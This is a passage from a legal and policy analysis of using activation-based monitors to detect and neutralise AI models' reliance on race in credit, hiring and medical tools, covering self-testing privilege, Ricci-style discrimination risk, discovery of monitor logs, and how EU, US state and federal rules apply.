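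It is unclear whether inferring race from an application breaks this rule. The word "inquire" suggests a question to the applicant, but "noting" could describe a log of probe readings. The exception for self-tests lets lenders ask about these traits to check their own compliance, but they must warn applicants if they will collect missing information from appearance or surname. The rule therefore treats inference from a surname as a form of collection.

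Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep using proxies to estimate the make-up of their applicant pools. The agency declined in its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), partly because the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

The self-test exception comes with a legal privilege, which the Federal Reserve added to Regulation B in 1997. If a lender voluntarily tests its own compliance, neither the government nor an applicant can obtain or use the results in a case under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* sets the conditions. The lender must design and use the test specifically to check compliance with the Act, and the test must create information that is not available in, and cannot be derived from, its loan or application files. If the results show that a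 violation is more likely than not, the lender must also take corrective action.

A continuous monitor would probably not qualify. The official commentary excludes analysis that a lender performs as part of processing or underwriting an application, which is when a runtime monitor operates. The model calculates activations from the application, so anyone with the file and the model could derive them. This weakens any argument by the lender that activations are new information because they do not appear in any file.

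Tests with invented applicants fit the definition much better, and the commentary mentions fictitious applicants and matched pairs. A lender could send pairs of invented applications through a copy of its live model and record the answers and the reliance scores. Swapping the name on a real application is less certain to qualify, because it produces a new result but starts from a loan file. The privilege therefore gives lenders a reason to prefer periodic tests over live monitoring.

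The privilege does not cover the method, scope or dates of the test, and it does not apply in a lawsuit brought only under state law. A lender that uses the results to defend itself loses the privilege. If the test identifies a real applicant whose rights the lender probably violated, the results stay privileged only if the lender offers that person a remedy. The privilege covers only voluntary tests, so a law that made monitoring compulsory would remove the protection.

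Lenders that ask applicants about race for a self-test must also keep the answers out of lending decisions. They could use the answers to measure a monitor's error rates for different groups, but not to decide whether to approve a flagged applicant.

### Does correcting a flagged decision discriminate?

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. Seventeen White and two Hispanic candidates scored high enough for immediate promotion, and no Black candidate did. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had done well. To justify its action, the city needed a strong basis in evidence that it would have lost the disparate-impact case, and a statistical gap between groups alone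 was not enough.

An applicant who lost an interview after a monitor's intervention could similarly argue that the model had already ranked the applicants and the company changed the ranking because of information about race. The applicant could also cite a 1991 amendment to Title VII, which forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, sex, colour, religion or national origin. A court might well treat a model's score for a résumé as the result of such a test.

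Later cases have strengthened this argument. In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at two universities. The case did not concern Title VII, but it made the court's opposition to racial preferences clearer. In Muldrow v. City of St. Louis (2024), the court held that a worker challenging a discriminatory job transfer has to show only some harm, not significant harm. The CFPB cites Ricci and the Harvard case in its 2026 rule, arguing that the risk of disparate-impact claims pushes lenders towards balancing results by race.

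The reply is that neutralising a trait for everyone differs from adjusting results by group. New Haven acted because of who had passed, without evidence that the exam had scored anyone differently because of race. A monitor looks for exactly that kind of difference in scoring. Write m(x, a) for the model's margin, where x is the rest of the application and a is the model's representation of race. Neutralising replaces a with the same midpoint, b, for every applicant:

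neutralised margin = m(x, b)

A group adjustment instead adds a bonus, k, for members of one group:

adjusted margin = m(x, a) + k

If the direction captures race correctly, changing an applicant's race does not affect the neutralised margin. Under the group adjustment, the applicant's race determines whether they get the bonus.

Suppose a White and a Black applicant have identical records, but the model gives them margins of 0.5 and −0.1 because it adds 0.3 for White applicants and subtracts 0.3 for Black applicants. Neutralising removes these adjustments, so both applicants get 0.2. A bonus of 0.6 for Black applicants would also make the two equal, at 0.5. If a third applicant, who is Black, lacks a licence that the job requires, neutralising still lets the missing licence lower their score. An employer trying to equalise interview rates, however, might keep raising the bonus until it outweighed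 the missing licence.

Legal scholars disagree about how much Ricci restricts employers from correcting an algorithm for discrimination. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that the decision makes it safer to design an algorithm to avoid discrimination from the start than to correct its results later. Pauline Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that employers may still audit an algorithm and change it for future decisions. The Supreme Court said in Ricci that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it fairly for everyone. In Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo (2013), a federal appeals court let a city replace an old promotion exam with a new one, because the city had not discarded particular results over the race of the people who passed.

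Neutralising every application from the start is therefore easier to defend than changing flagged results. An opponent could still argue that the edit classifies people by race, because its size depends on how the model represents each applicant. The employer would answer that the edit applies one formula to everyone and leaves them all with the same value. No leading case on Ricci has involved editing a model's activations, so the outcome is uncertain.

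Correcting only flagged decisions is riskier. If 3% of decisions relied on a protected attribute, almost half the flags would be false at the error rates assumed earlier, so the employer would change many results without good reason. A rule that corrected only decisions against Black applicants would also be a racial preference, especially as several of the models researchers have tested favour Black candidates. Even human review is a benefit, so the employer should offer it on the same terms whichever group the model disfavoured.

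British law reaches a similar result through different rules. Section 159 of the Equality Act lets an employer favour a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group, but only over someone equally qualified, and not as a routine policy. If neutralising worked properly, it would favour nobody and so would not need this exception.

### What a log could cost

A company that runs a monitor creates a record of its own possible violations, which a claimant in a US lawsuit could generally obtain in discovery. Employers have no equivalent of the lenders' self-test privilege, and federal courts have mostly refused to create a general privilege for self-criticism. A company can have its lawyers commission an audit, which may keep some of the findings confidential, but this is much less likely to protect a log that software produces every day as part of ordinary business.

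The raw numbers could also mislead a jury. A claimant could present every flag as evidence of discrimination, and the company could not show how many were probably mistakes unless it had measured the monitor's error rates during validation.

Deleting the log quickly reduces this risk but may violate a legal duty to keep it. A US company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and California requires employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. In Europe, applicants can ask for their personal data without suing, and that data could include a reliance score linked to their name. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), the Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated credit decision can demand an explanation of how the company used their data to reach it.

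A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company not to install a monitor. That would avoid creating a damaging log, but the company would lose the chance to correct its model and to show that it had tried to prevent discrimination. A company is in the worst position if it collects reliable flags and ignores them. Before switching the monitor on, it should decide who reads the flags, what error rate is low enough to act on them, and how soon someone must respond.

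Legislators can change these incentives. Texas's AI law gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through their own testing. In California, a court hearing an employment discrimination claim can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and how it responded to the results.

### Which rules could a monitor help to meet?

None of the rules in the table specifically requires a company to read a model's activations.

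| Rule | Applies from | Evidence or action it calls for | Would a probe alone comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Logs, testing, human oversight and monitoring in use | No |
| Section 1557 rule on patient care tools | 1 May 2025 | Checks for protected traits among a tool's inputs, and steps to reduce the risk | No |
| Colorado's automated-decision law | 1 January 2027 | Human review, among other duties | No |
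| California's employment rules | 1 October 2025 | Records, with bias testing relevant in court | No |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | 1 January 2027 | Notices, opt-outs and explanations | No |
| Illinois's employment law | 1 January 2026 | Notice, and no discriminatory effect, which outcome statistics can test | No |
| Texas's AI law | 1 January 2026 | No intent to discriminate, with no set form of evidence | It could only support a defence |
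| New York City's Local Law 144 | 5 July 2023 | Yearly outcome statistics from an independent auditor, and notice | No |

The EU's high-risk list includes AI for recruitment, for assessing people's creditworthiness and for emergency triage. Orrick explains that the amendments moved the compliance deadline for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as many medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. A recruitment system already on the market before its deadline has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although special rules apply to systems intended for public authorities.

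The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Those events could include reliance flags. Providers must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs after it is sold. Where appropriate, they must tell deployers how well it performs for particular groups, which a probe can't measure.

The requirement for human oversight is a better match for such a monitor. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. A flag could direct their attention to a doubtful decision, but a score of 0.8 would not help someone who didn't know what it measured. Providers and deployers must also generally keep logs for six months, which is in some tension with the duty to delete special-category data promptly after using it to correct bias.

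Under the Section 1557 rule, hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any trait the section covers as an input variable or factor, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. For a simple risk score, the developer's list of variables may be enough to identify such use. An X-ray model may encode race without having it as an input variable, and it is unclear whether such encoding counts as a "factor". A reliance test could help a hospital decide which tools need closer attention, but the hospital would still have to act on the result.

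Colorado's position has changed most. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI Act, which had never taken effect, with a narrower law. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift from regulating the technology towards regulating its real-world outcomes. The state's draft rules of 6 October include requirements for meaningful human review and a presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision. A probe measures how race affects the tool, so it would not settle whether the tool influences the person making the decision.

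The start date is 1 January 2027, but enforcement is less certain. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, says the attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw notes that this promise isn't binding and asks for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups have asked for stronger rules. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was on hold after Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the earlier law in April.

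California's employment rules forbid automated tools that discriminate, including through proxies, but do not require bias testing. Its privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law. They apply only to businesses that the state's privacy act covers (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). An employer can refuse to let applicants opt out of a hiring tool if, among other conditions, the tool works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Reliance scores could help show that the tool does not discriminate, but the employer would also need evidence that it predicts performance at work.

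Illinois forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, regardless of intent, and bans using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. Outcome statistics are direct evidence for the first prohibition, and an employer could check the second by changing the ZIP code on an application and seeing whether the result changes. Texas instead forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. In Texas, a low reliance score might help a company's defense, but a series of high scores that the company ignored could support the state attorney general's case against it.

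New York City's rule is the most specific. Before using an automated hiring tool, an employer must have an independent auditor calculate selection or scoring rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit must be less than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary. A monitor of reliance, however accurate, could not replace these figures. The law doesn't require the audit to cover age or disability.

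### Federal attempts to override state law

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override these laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

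Congress could override state laws by statute. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted in June. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the override as covering state laws on AI development. An override limited to development would probably leave New York City's audit rule in place, because that rule applies to employers that use hiring tools. But it could block a future state law requiring developers to build monitors into their models or give auditors access to activations.

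After the Democrats' gains in the November midterms, Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, although she thinks a federal standard is possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).
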